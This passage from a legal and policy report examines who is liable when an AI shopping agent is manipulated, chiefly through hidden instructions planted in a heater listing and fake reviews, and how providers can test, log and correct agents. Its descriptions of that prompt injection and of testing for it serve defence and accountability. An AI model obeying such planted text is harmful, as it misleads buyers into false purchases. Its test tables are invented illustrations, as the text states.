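What the buyer can expect from an agent depends partly on how other agents perform. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test in which nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs. The provider could use this to argue that being fooled is normal for current agents. But one model, Claude Opus, never bought the fake deal, so the buyer could reply that the provider should have chosen a safer model. Neither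 argument should decide the case alone, because a single test with an obviously fake deal is limited evidence of how agents handle hidden text in a heater listing.

An American buyer could sue under her state's consumer law or for negligent misrepresentation, which covers carelessly giving false information in a transaction where one has a financial interest. The sales commission helps prove that interest. However, some states limit this claim to information used in business dealings, so a woman buying a heater for her bedroom may not qualify. The FTC would rely on Section 5 of the FTC Act.

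In the UK, the provider must use reasonable care and skill if the buyer pays for the agent. If she doesn't pay, she has to argue that the provider took on responsibility for the advice and that she reasonably relied on it, a test from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). CMS thinks providers could face damages claims from consumers. It also says an agent's error can be a misleading practice, whether the agent invented the information or misread a shop's page.

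If the provider compensates the buyer, it can try to recover the money from the seller, which also deceived the provider. The provider could also withhold future commissions or remove the seller's products from the agent.

### The model developer and the buyer

The model's developer has no contract with the buyer and did not advertise the heater. The buyer would have to show that the developer owed her a duty to prevent purely financial loss, which courts seldom recognise between strangers. The developer would also argue that it sold a general-purpose tool, warned its customers about prompt injection and left the safeguards to the agent provider. That defence is weaker if the developer marketed the model as safe for unsupervised shopping. As in the Rytr case, the FTC would need evidence that the developer knew or had reason to know how its customer was using the model. A company that both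 builds the model and offers the agent answers as the agent provider.

The buyer has broken no rule, but she bears the loss if the others' defences succeed. She also has to limit that loss, so a court may refuse to compensate her for what she could have avoided with a free return. The provider may argue that she should have read the listing, but this argument is weak here because the page contained nothing about noise that she could have seen.

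The table shows who could realistically bring a case.

| Party | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Buyer, FTC, state attorneys general, rival sellers | Buyer, authorities, consumer groups, rivals in many countries | Buyer, CMA |
| Review broker | FTC, state attorneys general, marketplaces | Authorities, consumer groups, rivals in many countries | CMA |
| Marketplace | Hardly anyone, unless its own words or conduct misled the buyer | Authorities; buyer if it knew | CMA; buyer if it knew |
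| Agent provider | FTC, state attorneys general; buyer, often only in arbitration | Authorities, consumer groups; buyer, usually if it was careless | CMA; buyer, usually if it was careless |
| Model developer | FTC, if it had reason to know of the deception | Hardly anyone | Hardly anyone |

Rival sellers may have the strongest reason to sue. The maker of the €55 heater lost a sale each time the agent picked the loud one, so its total losses can be large enough to justify hiring a lawyer. In the US, the Lanham Act lets companies sue over false advertising that reduces their sales.

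### Changing one fact

If the provider earns no commission, the complaint about hidden payments disappears, but the claim that this was the quietest heater is still false. In the US, negligent misrepresentation becomes harder to prove, though a subscription fee may count as the required financial interest. In the EU, the provider looks more like the newspaper in *RLvS*, particularly if it recommends products without offering a checkout.

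If a researcher reported two months earlier that heater listings contained hidden instructions, and the provider did nothing, the provider can no longer easily claim that it took care. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a US appeals court held a marketing network liable for fake news sites that its affiliates used to sell diet products. LeadClick had not created the sites, but it knew about the deception and had the power to stop it. An agent provider that keeps earning commission on the same listings after a warning is close to LeadClick's position. The CMA also expects a business to act especially quickly to fix an agent that reaches many people.

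When a retailer's own agent recommends a heater that the retailer sells, the agent's provider is also the seller, and the buyer can reclaim the price from a company she can find. The retailer has to deliver a heater that matches its description, even if the false noise figure came from a supplier. This case closely resembles *Moffatt*, because the retailer made a claim about its own product and could have measured the noise.

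### Intent and knowledge

What a business has to have known depends on the claim:

- **Nothing:** a contract claim against the seller, deception under Section 5, or an order to stop a misleading practice under the UCPD.
- **It was careless:** negligent misrepresentation, or damages for unfair practices in Germany.
- **It knew of the problem or of clear signs of it:** damages from an EU marketplace that hosted the listing.
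- **It lied knowingly or recklessly:** fraud.

The seller's intent is easy to infer, because hiding instructions to AI agents in a heater listing is deliberate. To decide what the provider knew, courts would normally look at what its staff knew. The hidden text passed through the provider's systems and may still be in its records, but no employee would have known about one sentence among millions of stored pages. If a simple filter would have caught the text, the provider's failure to catch it is better evidence of carelessness than of knowledge.

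Laws that depend on intent are harder to apply when an agent does something nobody asked for. In Senate testimony described by Zweifel-Keegan, law professor Paul Ohm argued that hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents because those laws require a person to access a computer intentionally. Consumer law mostly avoids this problem because many of its rules do not require intent.

### Proving that the manipulation caused the purchase

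The provider can also argue that its agent might have picked the loud heater anyway. A language model can make different choices when given the same request, so nobody can reliably reproduce that one purchase. An expert could instead repeat the request many times with and without the planted text and fake reviews. Suppose these were the results, which are also invented.

| What the agent reads | Picks the loud heater in 100 runs |
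|---|---|
| Planted text and fake reviews | 70 |
| Planted text only | 60 |
| Fake reviews only | 45 |
| Neither | 20 |

If the manipulation never stops the agent from buying the heater when it otherwise would have, about 20 of the 70 purchases would have happened anyway, and the manipulation caused the other 50. The chance that it caused this purchase is therefore 50 ÷ 70, or about 71%. American and English courts normally require causation to be more likely than not, so 71% would be enough. German courts require more certainty and might not accept a percentage like this without other evidence.

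Removing only the planted text would have prevented 25 of the 70 purchases (36%), and removing only the reviews would have prevented 10 (14%). Neither alone was more likely than not to have made the difference, although together they were. This does not help the seller, which was responsible for both, but it does help the broker unless the court holds the broker and seller jointly liable for acting together.

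The buyer also has to show what the agent would have bought without the manipulation. If it would have chosen another loud heater at €79, the manipulation caused her no loss. The test is only useful if the provider has kept the page and can still run the same version of the model, since an update can change which products it chooses. Authorities avoid most of these difficulties because they only have to show that a practice was likely to affect consumers' decisions.

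### Warnings and contract terms

Most AI services warn that their answers may be wrong. This gives users a reason for caution, but it doesn't correct a claim that a heater runs at 35 decibels or tell users that someone may have planted that claim. Under Section 5, a general disclaimer doesn't normally cure a specific false statement.

According to Hogan Lovells' *AI agents under antitrust and consumer protection*, the Italian competition authority closed its cases against the chatbot companies DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI after they promised to improve their warnings about invented or inaccurate answers. The law firm concludes that warnings should stay visible throughout the conversation, use the customer's language and describe specific risks. A provider that follows this advice reduces its legal risk but is still responsible for a misleading recommendation.

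Terms that exclude all liability protect companies less in Europe than in the US. The law firm CMS considers a blanket exclusion unfair and unenforceable under the UK's Consumer Rights Act, and the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive leads to a similar result. American law lets companies exclude many implied promises and cap what they owe, though usually not for fraud. A $100 cap would not affect a $39 claim, however, and many state consumer laws don't let customers waive their rights.

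An arbitration clause matters more. US courts generally enforce these clauses, even if they bar class actions, following the Supreme Court's decision in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Many clauses still allow customers to go to small-claims court, but few will do so over $39. In the EU, a clause that forces a consumer into arbitration may be unfair, and in the UK it is automatically unfair for claims of up to £5,000.

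Customers have occasionally made these arbitration clauses expensive for the companies that wrote them. Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement in 2021 after about 75,000 people filed separate demands over its Echo speakers, because the company had to pay fees for each demand.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The agent's provider would therefore argue that the seller supplied the noise figure. The buyer would reply that the provider helped create the statement. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

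A court could assess each part of the agent's answer separately. The provider has a reasonable argument that Section 230 protects it for "35 decibels", because the agent repeated that figure from the listing. "The quietest heater in your budget" is a comparison that the provider's own software produced, and is much harder to attribute to the seller. Section 230 should not protect the provider's failure to disclose its commission either, because that omission is the provider's own. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI systems that generate content, but the Court did not decide the question.

 

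Providers may also claim a right to free speech. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece by Keith Fentonmiller, uses this argument against the FTC's proposed policy statement on altered AI outputs. Fentonmiller objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer and ignores Supreme Court decisions that protect interactive software as speech. The objection has some force for answers about politics or history but little for the heater recommendation, because the US Constitution does not protect misleading commercial claims.

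### Losses too small to sue over

Few people would go to court to recover €39. But if the same listing misled 10,000 buyers, they would lose €390,000 in total, and the provider would earn €63,200 in commission.

In the EU, approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of all the misled buyers under the Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023. In Germany, the organisation has to show that the case may affect at least 50 consumers, and consumers must register to receive money. Dutch law normally includes residents of the Netherlands unless they opt out, which works much better for small losses because most people never register. A court would still need to identify the affected buyers, and the provider's order records would be the obvious source.

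American class actions can serve the same purpose, but arbitration clauses often block them. The FTC and state attorneys general can still sue because they are not bound by clauses they never signed. But in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use its usual route to court to obtain refunds for breaches of Section 5. The agency can still seek refunds from a seller or broker that broke its rule on fake reviews. To obtain refunds from an agent provider that breached only Section 5, it would first have to win an administrative order and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. State attorneys general can often obtain refunds more directly.

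The UK has no general class action for consumer claims that includes people automatically. The CMA partly makes up for this because it can fine a business and order it to compensate customers without going to court. This may be the most practical route for the heater buyers in any of the three systems, if the CMA decides to pursue the case.

### Cases and investigations so far

No court appears to have decided who is liable when an AI shopping agent gives a manipulated recommendation, and no authority has announced an investigation into such a recommendation. The closest official request in the US concerns missing information about where products are made. In September 2026, Senators Tammy Baldwin and Rick Scott asked the FTC to examine Amazon's Alexa and Walmart's Sparky, according to TechSpot's *Senators urge FTC to investigate whether Amazon and Walmart chatbots obscure "Made in USA" information*.

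The senators relied on a report from Columbia University's Center for Law and the Economy. When the center's researchers asked Alexa for American-made products, Alexa first replied that it could not access that information, but it gave them a list when they reworded the request. Amazon denied withholding the information deliberately and said it was improving the tool. Manipulation is also hard to prove when, as here, rewording a question can change the answer.

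Two recent government actions could show how far existing consumer law applies to AI products, though neither concerns shopping. On 14 October, in its largest AI inquiry, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026). The agency also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the inquiry concerns possible consumer protection violations. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about its chatbot's safety.

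New York may address recommendations sooner. Its attorney general has set up a unit to police AI developers and chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* (2026). Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reports that the state's financial regulator is separately asking how financial companies and AI developers use agents that deal with consumers. The regulator is also asking who pays for recommendations of credit cards and bank accounts, as a court would ask about the heater.

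## Testing, recording and correcting what an agent does

When a buyer or an authority asks why an agent recommended a loud heater, the provider can answer only from tests it ran and records it kept beforehand. The CMA's guidance of March 2026 is a practical starting point. Its four steps are to tell customers about the agent, train it, monitor it and correct it.

The guidance is not legally binding (RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026), and it mostly addresses businesses that use agents to deal with their own customers, for example to process refunds. However, when Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) confirmed that the same consumer law applies to personal agents. Eight days earlier, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF, 2026) had written to ministers about what it expects of firms that launch such agents. The forum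 brings together the CMA and the UK regulators for finance, data protection and communications.

The law behind the guidance is binding, and the CMA is using its new powers. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA imposed over £11.8 million in fines and ordered over £2.3 million in redress between April and October.

### The four steps for a shopping agent

Under the CMA's guidance, businesses should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, and should not overstate what the AI can do. Users of a shopping agent already know it is software, so overstatement is the greater risk. For example, a provider should not claim that its agent "searches every shop" when some shops block it. The CMA also expects suppliers to explain risks and limitations at sign-up, and to give users the information they need while using the agent, such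 as what could happen if they let it act without asking.

In the guidance, training covers adjusting the model as well as the standing instructions, data and program code that many providers use to control another company's model. The agent must respect customers' legal rights, avoid misleading them and properly obtain any consent the law requires. A shopping agent therefore needs a rule about ticking the box that waives the customer's right to withdraw from a download purchase. A retailer's refund agent has to distinguish a faulty product from a change of mind, because different time limits and refund amounts apply.

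The CMA treats testing before launch as part of training. It suggests unit tests, which check one behaviour at a time, and A/B tests, which compare two versions. Cooley's *AI Agents and Consumer Law* recommends that businesses using another company's agent write that company's commitments into the contract where possible.

Monitoring requires people to read real exchanges, but the guidance does not say how many. If 1% of recommendations are misleading, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.99^100). With a sample of 300, the chance falls to 5%. Reviewers should read extra cases where mistakes are more likely or more costly, such as subscriptions, expensive orders and products that earn the provider a commission.

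Providers have to correct faults quickly, especially if the agent deals with vulnerable customers. A provider could require approval for every purchase while its engineers look for the cause. Cooley warns that fixing a fault is no defence to earlier breaches, so the provider should also find the buyers who received a faulty recommendation and offer them redress. Releasing new abilities in stages makes problems easier to contain. Wiggin, a law firm, reports that the DRCF suggested this so that the abilities can be monitored in real time.

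### Testing whether commission changes the choice

Suppose a provider tells users that commissions never affect its recommendations. To test this, the provider gives its agent the same request for a cordless vacuum cleaner 800 times, each time in a new conversation. The agent sees the same eight listings each time, in random order, as in the ACES experiments, so that position cannot explain the result. In half of the runs, the data for one product includes a flag showing that its seller pays commission. The results below are invented.

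| Version | Runs | Times the agent chose the product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the commission flag | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Without the flag | 400 | 52 | 13% |

The difference is 7 percentage points. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so some difference would appear by chance. The standard error measures how large such chance differences typically are:

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 400 + 0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points

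Dividing 7 by 2.6 gives a z-score of about 2.7. If the flag had no effect, fewer than 1 in 100 such tests would produce a difference this large in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 2 to 12 points.

The provider now has good evidence that its claim is false, at least for these products. The simplest remedy is to remove the flag from the data the model reads, since the model does not need it to compare vacuum cleaners. Ordinary code can add the commission disclosure after the model has chosen a product. The provider should then repeat the test.

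A smaller test could easily have missed the problem. With 100 runs of each version and the same percentages, the z-score would be only 1.3, which is weak evidence. Even 400 runs of each are too few to rule out a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13% to 16%, the provider would need about 2,200 runs of each version. Before seeing any results, it should decide how small an effect matters and set the number of runs accordingly.

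The test counts only choices, so it misses an agent that chooses fairly but describes the paying seller's product more favorably. People could check for this by comparing the agent's summaries without knowing which ones came from runs with the flag. The test also misses commissions that affect which shops the agent searches. It covers only one request from one kind of user, though the user's apparent wealth affected the results in the sponsored-flight tests. The result may no longer hold after a model update.

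### Tests for planted text, fake reviews and spending limits

The provider can test for planted text by running the comparison from the heater case before launch instead of after a complaint. It should count how often the agent picks the heater and how often it repeats the false noise figure. It should put the planted text in different places, including reviews and replies from outside tools. Passing shows only that the agent resisted the attacks the provider tried, so the provider has to add new attacks to the test as they appear.

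To test how an agent handles fake reviews, the provider could take two identical products and add 200 five-star reviews, all dated the same weekend, to one of them. The provider then checks whether the agent favours that product and whether it mentions that the reviews were posted so close together. Another version of the test should include an innocent explanation for the timing, to show how often the agent would cast doubt on an honest seller.

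Spending limits need the strictest test. If the buyer's limit is €100 in total, the agent should refuse or ask her before accepting any of these:

- filters for €94 plus €8 delivery;
- filters for €94 every month;
- a second €60 order on the same day as the first;
- a price in dollars that comes to more than €100.

Even if the model stays within the limit in all 400 test runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.75% (3 ÷ 400, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). At that rate, it would make about 7,500 mistakes in a million similar purchases. The provider should therefore enforce the limit in ordinary code that the model cannot override, and use the test to check that the code counts delivery, repeat payments and earlier orders.

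Sellers can set limits too. In the consultancy briefing *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) advises businesses to check who runs an agent and what its user has allowed it to do. Some agents will look exactly like a logged-in customer, so he also recommends controls on the action itself: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the order. For example, a shop could ask for confirmation by text message before accepting an order for 11 vacuum cleaners, whether a person or an agent placed it.

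### Published benchmarks

Providers can also use tests that researchers have published. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents break EU law when a user makes an ordinary request. The researchers wrote 60 requests, expanded them to 600 and ran each ten times on seven models. In one scenario, an insurance company's agent has to summarise a video of a car accident. The agent fails if it also switches on a function that detects voices, because this could breach data protection law.

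The share of runs without an unlawful action ranged from 38.1% for Qwen3 14B to 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-4.1 at 49.5%. Adding the text of the relevant laws to Gemini's instructions made almost no difference. A provider should therefore not expect an agent to follow the CRD just because its standing instructions include the text.

These figures do not mean that today's shopping agents break the law half the time. All seven models date from 2025 and are several generations behind the best current ones. The consumer protection scenario concerns personalised prices, not shopping for a user, and has no separate score. In the insurance scenario, the agent's instructions were to be as comprehensive as possible and not to ask for permission, which encourages it to collect too much data. The scoring also counts as unlawful some actions that a real company might be able to justify.

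On the benchmark, GPT-4.1's 95% confidence interval is 45.7% to 53.2% if Lichkovski and colleagues treat every request as independent, but it widens to 40.2% to 58.8% when they allow for related requests. Similarly, a provider that runs 800 tests with one set of vacuum cleaners will learn a lot about how an agent handles those products but much less about how it shops in general. The provider will learn more from fewer runs on each of many products.

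Other benchmarks cover more of what a shopping agent does. AgentDojo, from 2024, tests resistance to prompt injection, and *DECEPTICON* and *SusBench* test resistance to dark patterns. Developers may train later models on public test questions, which would inflate the scores. Lichkovski and colleagues keep five of their six scenarios private for this reason, and a provider should also keep some of its own tests private.

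### What a log should contain

Tests show how an agent usually behaves, but a dispute concerns one purchase. The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) includes "strong audit logs" among the safeguards for a personal shopping agent. It does not list what the logs should contain, but the disputes described in earlier sections suggest the following.

| Record | What to keep | Question it helps answer |
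|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The buyer's own words, her spending limits and her approval settings | Did the agent do what she asked? |
| Options seen | Every product the agent compared, with its price and position | Was there a better or cheaper one? |
| Sources read | A copy of each page, including text people cannot see, and replies from outside tools | Did someone plant text or post fake reviews? |
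| Payments received | Any commission or fee for each option, including those the agent rejected | Could money have affected the choice? |
| Approval | The recommendation and final screen she saw, and what she pressed | Did she agree to this price, seller and subscription? |
| Model version | The model, standing instructions, settings and ranking code in use at the time | Can an expert repeat the choice? |

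In the case of the €94 filters, such a log would show the buyer's instruction, the page as the agent read it, and that she had not approved a subscription. She could use the copy of the page as evidence against the seller and the rest as evidence against the agent provider.

The model's own explanation of its choice is weaker evidence. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists visible reasoning among the themes of a DRCF discussion paper on AI agents. A written explanation can help engineers find a fault, but it may leave out what influenced the choice, as in the hotel experiment. A log should therefore always include what the agent read, even if it also includes the agent's reasons.

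Sellers need their own records, because in the EU and the UK they have to prove that they gave the required information before the order. A seller should keep the version of the page it served, the words on the order button and any confirmation it received from the agent provider. If it serves agents a different page from the one people see, it should keep both.

Providers should also record their corrections. The CMA values logs partly because they can demonstrate "swift action to address problems". A useful entry would give the date of the first complaint, the cause, the change and the result of the next test. But if the record shows that staff knew about planted text for two months and did nothing, a buyer will find it much easier to prove carelessness.

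### How much privacy law allows

A complete log is also a detailed record of someone's private life. Shopping requests can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a religion. Browser agents may capture even more, since screenshots taken inside a shopping account can include addresses and past orders.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version, a business may keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. Possible future use is therefore a poor reason to keep every search indefinitely. The DRCF paper applies the same principle to agents, which, in Lewis Silkin's summary, should have access to data on a "need-to-know basis". Health data require a further legal justification.

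But under the GDPR, a customer's right to have her data deleted does not apply where the business needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. A copy of a public product page also contains little or nothing about the customer, so the provider can store it separately from her name and instruction and link them only if there is a dispute.

The law sets no fixed period for keeping such logs. One reasonable approach would be to delete searches that led to no purchase after a few weeks and keep the full log of each purchase for at least 13 months. That is the longest a buyer in the EU or the UK normally has to report an unauthorised payment. After that, the provider could keep only a shorter record of the instruction, product, seller, commission and approval until contract claims expire, which usually takes six years in England. However, an expert could not reproduce the agent's choice once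 the full log was deleted. For products that can cause injury, the provider should also keep the result of any recall check, because injury claims can arise years later.

Privacy law can help the buyer get the evidence. She can ask the provider for a copy of her personal data, usually free of charge, and the provider normally has a month to respond. The copy should include her instructions and the recommendations she received. It may not include the agent's standing instructions or the commissions on products the agent rejected. She might need a court order to get those.

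### Where these checks fail

A provider that tests only at launch will miss later changes, such as the shift in position bias that followed a model update in ACES. Cooley advises businesses to test extensively whenever they change the agent's implementation and to keep reviewing it in between. A provider that uses another company's model should stay on a fixed version where it can, so that it can test each update before the update reaches buyers. Otherwise, it can run a short set of tests every day and investigate when the results shift.

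Relying on a disclaimer is another mistake, and fixing a fault is usually a better use of time than writing a longer warning about it. A provider cannot advertise an agent that "always finds the best deal" and then state in its terms that users must check everything themselves. The CMA says the terms must match the marketing and must not surprise consumers about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Meta made its terms for Muse fairer after the CMA raised the issue.

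Human review can also become a formality. A reviewer checking 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each, which is not enough to open the listing and compare the alternatives. The DRCF paper warns against such rubber-stamping in decisions with legal or otherwise significant consequences. A 100% approval rate could mean that the agent's recommendations are excellent or that reviewers aren't checking them carefully. The provider can find out which by secretly adding 20 recommendations with known errors to the review queue. If reviewers approve most of these, they need fewer cases, better information or the authority to stop an order.

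Buyers who approve their own purchases can fall into the same habit. The CMA warns that people who delegate for a long time may become less able to spot mistakes. A provider can test its approval screen with volunteers by occasionally showing the wrong seller, a higher price or an added subscription, and counting how many people notice before they approve. If few do, a record of a buyer's approval is weak evidence that she knew what she was agreeing to.

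## What duty of care agent providers should owe

Under current law, the buyer of the loud heater can usually recover her €39 from the agent provider only if the provider was careless. Lawmakers could demand more of providers. The main options are a duty not to deceive, a duty of reasonable care, a duty of loyalty (to put the customer's interests first when they conflict with the provider's) and strict liability. Only the duty of reasonable care is strictly a "duty of care", but people often use the phrase for whatever a business owes its customers.

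| Standard | What the provider must do | What the buyer must prove | Who bears the loss if nobody was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | Make no misleading claims, and disclose what matters to her choice | A misleading claim or omission that caused her loss | Usually the buyer, though an authority can stop the claim |
| Reasonable care | Take the precautions a sensible provider would take | A missing precaution that would have prevented her loss | The buyer |
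| Loyalty | Put her interest first, and avoid conflicts she has not agreed to | A conflict she did not agree to | The buyer, if there was no conflict |
| Strict liability | Pay whenever the agent causes a defined kind of loss | The agent's failure and the loss it caused | The provider |

A provider can owe several of these duties at once, as lawyers do to their clients. Loyalty alone does not guarantee competence. In *Bristol and West v Mothew* (1996), the English Court of Appeal said that someone who "loyally does his incompetent best" is not disloyal.

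A duty of loyalty helps a buyer most when she cannot prove a loss. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital* (2014), a consultant negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for the buyers while taking €10 million from the seller. The UK Supreme Court held that the money belonged to the buyers. Under the same rule, the heater buyer could claim the provider's €6.32 commission without showing what a quieter heater would have cost.

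### Whether existing law is enough for now

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson would keep to existing law for now. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he said in September that if Congress eventually considers new powers, it should not listen only to established companies about how they want to be regulated. In April he told a Senate committee that the FTC should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) quotes the agency's head of consumer protection, Chris Mufarrige, as having "no appetite for anything AI-related" in new rules.

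Section 5 of the FTC Act already covers hidden commissions and false claims about products such as heaters. It can hold a provider to something like a duty of loyalty based on its advertising. For example, a provider that promises its agent "works only for you" is being deceptive if it lets commissions change the ranking. Detailed rules written for this year's agents could also be out of date before they take effect.

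Waiting to see whether existing law fails is risky because nobody may notice when it does. A buyer who loses €39 to a hidden instruction normally doesn't know it, so she doesn't complain and no case reaches a court. A lack of cases is therefore poor evidence that the law works. Ferguson says that "audit trails tell the real story", but the buyer cannot see the provider's audit trail.

DIGITALEUROPE, the industry association, made the same case in Europe before the Commission proposed the DFA. Its view is reasonable when the buyer approves the purchase on a clear screen, but much less convincing when nobody reviews it.

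### Labels, portable profiles and off buttons

Bartholomew and Becher want regulators to act before the design of AI shopping "hardens around platform incentives". In The Regulatory Review, they propose three measures:

- "algorithmic nutrition labels", which would show in a standard format which sources an agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weighs products;
- data portability, so that people can take their preferences, shopping history and agent profile to a competitor;
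- an "off button" for purchases with a personal or political meaning, such as a gift or a boycott.

Outside auditors would check the labels. The rules would expire after a set period unless lawmakers renewed them, which partly addresses the concern about outdated rules.

Shoppers would probably ignore most of the labels, judging by the experiments on disclosure. The labels could still give journalists, regulators and competing providers audited facts to compare. Portability would make it easier to leave an agent that gives bad advice, but a portable profile would also help a seller estimate what someone will pay. The off button lets us keep choosing things for ourselves and for other people, which Bartholomew and Becher think has a value that an efficient agent can destroy.

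These measures would make it easier to detect manipulation and to leave a bad agent, but they would not return €39 to the heater buyer. Lawmakers would still have to choose a liability rule.

### Compliance by protocol

Christoph Busch agrees that waiting is now riskier than acting. In his report for CERRE, he points out that the EU regulated online platforms only when doing so had become difficult and costly. He would reform the law in steps, first settling whether contracts made by agents are valid, how a buyer using an agent can accept the duty to pay, and how to protect agents from manipulation. Updated guidance on the existing directives could clarify some of this without a new law. He also calls for clarity on who is liable when an agent does something its user did not expect, but does not say who should be.

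Busch's most original proposal is "compliance by protocol". A protocol is a common format in which agents and shops exchange product details, orders and payments, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol or the Agent Payment Protocol. Busch suggests building information duties, consent and dispute resolution into these formats, so that a sale cannot easily go through without them.

In the case of the €94 filters, it might work like this:

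1. The protocol requires every offer to state the total price, the seller's identity and the length of any subscription in separate fields.
2. The shop enters "monthly, until cancelled" in the subscription field.
3. Ordinary code in the agent compares that entry with the buyer's instruction, finds no permission for a subscription and asks her.
4. If she doesn't agree, the order lacks the required record of consent and the shop's system rejects it.

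The agent would not have to detect pale text under a button. The same record could help decide who pays if something still went wrong.

A protocol can require a shop to state a heater's noise level, but it cannot check that the figure is accurate. It also does little for agents that click through ordinary web pages. Whoever writes the protocol would gain influence over how consumer law works in practice, so public authorities would need a say in its design. Busch would wait until it is clearer which protocols the market will use before turning existing design rules into protocol rules, even though this means some of the delay he warns against. Several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series in which his report appeared, though the views are his own.

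Tamim (2025) reports in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* that Busch, in an earlier paper, wanted agents to record the reasons for their decisions, let users override them and resist hijacking. Tamim adds that the Commission's consultation raised the possibility of reversing the burden of proof where consumers lack information. The provider in the heater example would then have to show that its commission did not affect the choice. This might help buyers more than a stricter duty would, because the provider already has the records.

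### What consumer groups want

BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a checklist published in March 2026, calls for more trustworthy online advice and clearer rules on AI contracts. It puts the harm from unfair practices across the whole digital environment at €7.9 billion a year or more. In BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, its director general, Agustín Reyna, welcomed the Commission's proposal the day before it was published as a way to draw "clear redlines". Sibony and colleagues consider it an open question whether the proposal protects people well enough when they use AI agents.

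American groups put more emphasis on whose interests the agent serves. In the Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, Ben Winters calls agents a "dream scenario for surveillance pricing", where a company sets prices based on what it knows about each customer. In his view, agents get more data, trust and access than earlier products, with even less responsibility. Groundwork Collaborative's *Lindsay Owens Asks “How Do We Stop AI Agents From Becoming* goes further, claiming that AI helpers operate under none of the rules that govern their human equivalents.

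The bans on deception and unfair practices already apply to agent providers, so Owens's claim is too strong. But she is right that a human who buys on someone else's behalf usually owes that person more than honesty.

### The case for loyalty

People who hire a lawyer or a buyer's estate agent cannot easily check the work, and they have to reveal things that a dishonest adviser could exploit. The law therefore makes such advisers *fiduciaries*, who owe their clients loyalty. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* compares AI agents to these advisers. Most people assume their agent works for them, but the company that controls it may profit from advertising, surveillance or fees from others.

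Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* turns this into requirements. Software cannot be a fiduciary, since it cannot consent to the role or answer for breaking its promises, so the duty has to fall on the business that operates it. That business would have to resist hidden commissions, use personal data only for its customers' benefit, and organise its governance around their interests. Consumer Reports has an interest in the idea because it is developing such agents itself. It also plans to test benchmarks that measure loyalty, and one of these could include the comparison, described earlier, of choices with and without a commission flag.

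The duty of loyalty would also cover what the agent reveals. In the headphone experiments by Alavi and Nozari, a seller's side could estimate the buyer's budget from the questions her agent asked. A loyal provider could not sell that information, but an accidental leak would fall under the duty of care.

Regulators have handled commissions on financial advice in two ways. US brokers must act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, but they may still earn commissions. Since the end of 2012, Britain has banned commissions on most new retail investment advice, so clients pay for the advice directly. The ban removed a conflict of interest, but many people with small savings did not want to pay or could not afford to. A similar ban for shopping agents might lead some providers of free agents to charge a monthly subscription.

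Courts do not treat everyone who helps with a purchase as a fiduciary. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders owed no duty of loyalty, because they were pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One customer still won under consumer credit law, partly because the undisclosed commission was 55% of the total charge for his loan.

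A retailer's agent resembles those dealers. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* says nobody should be shocked if Walmart's agent works for Walmart. An independent agent that offers to find "the best heater for you" is closer to the consultant in the hotel case. A court could rule differently on the two agents even if they ran on the same model.

### Information fiduciaries and divided loyalties

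Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed extending fiduciary duties to large internet companies. He called them "information fiduciaries" because, like doctors and lawyers, they hold sensitive information about people who depend on them. In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill based on the idea.

The best-known critics are Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they mainly object that a company such as Facebook already owes duties to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. As long as its money comes from advertisers, the company has little economic reason to put users first.

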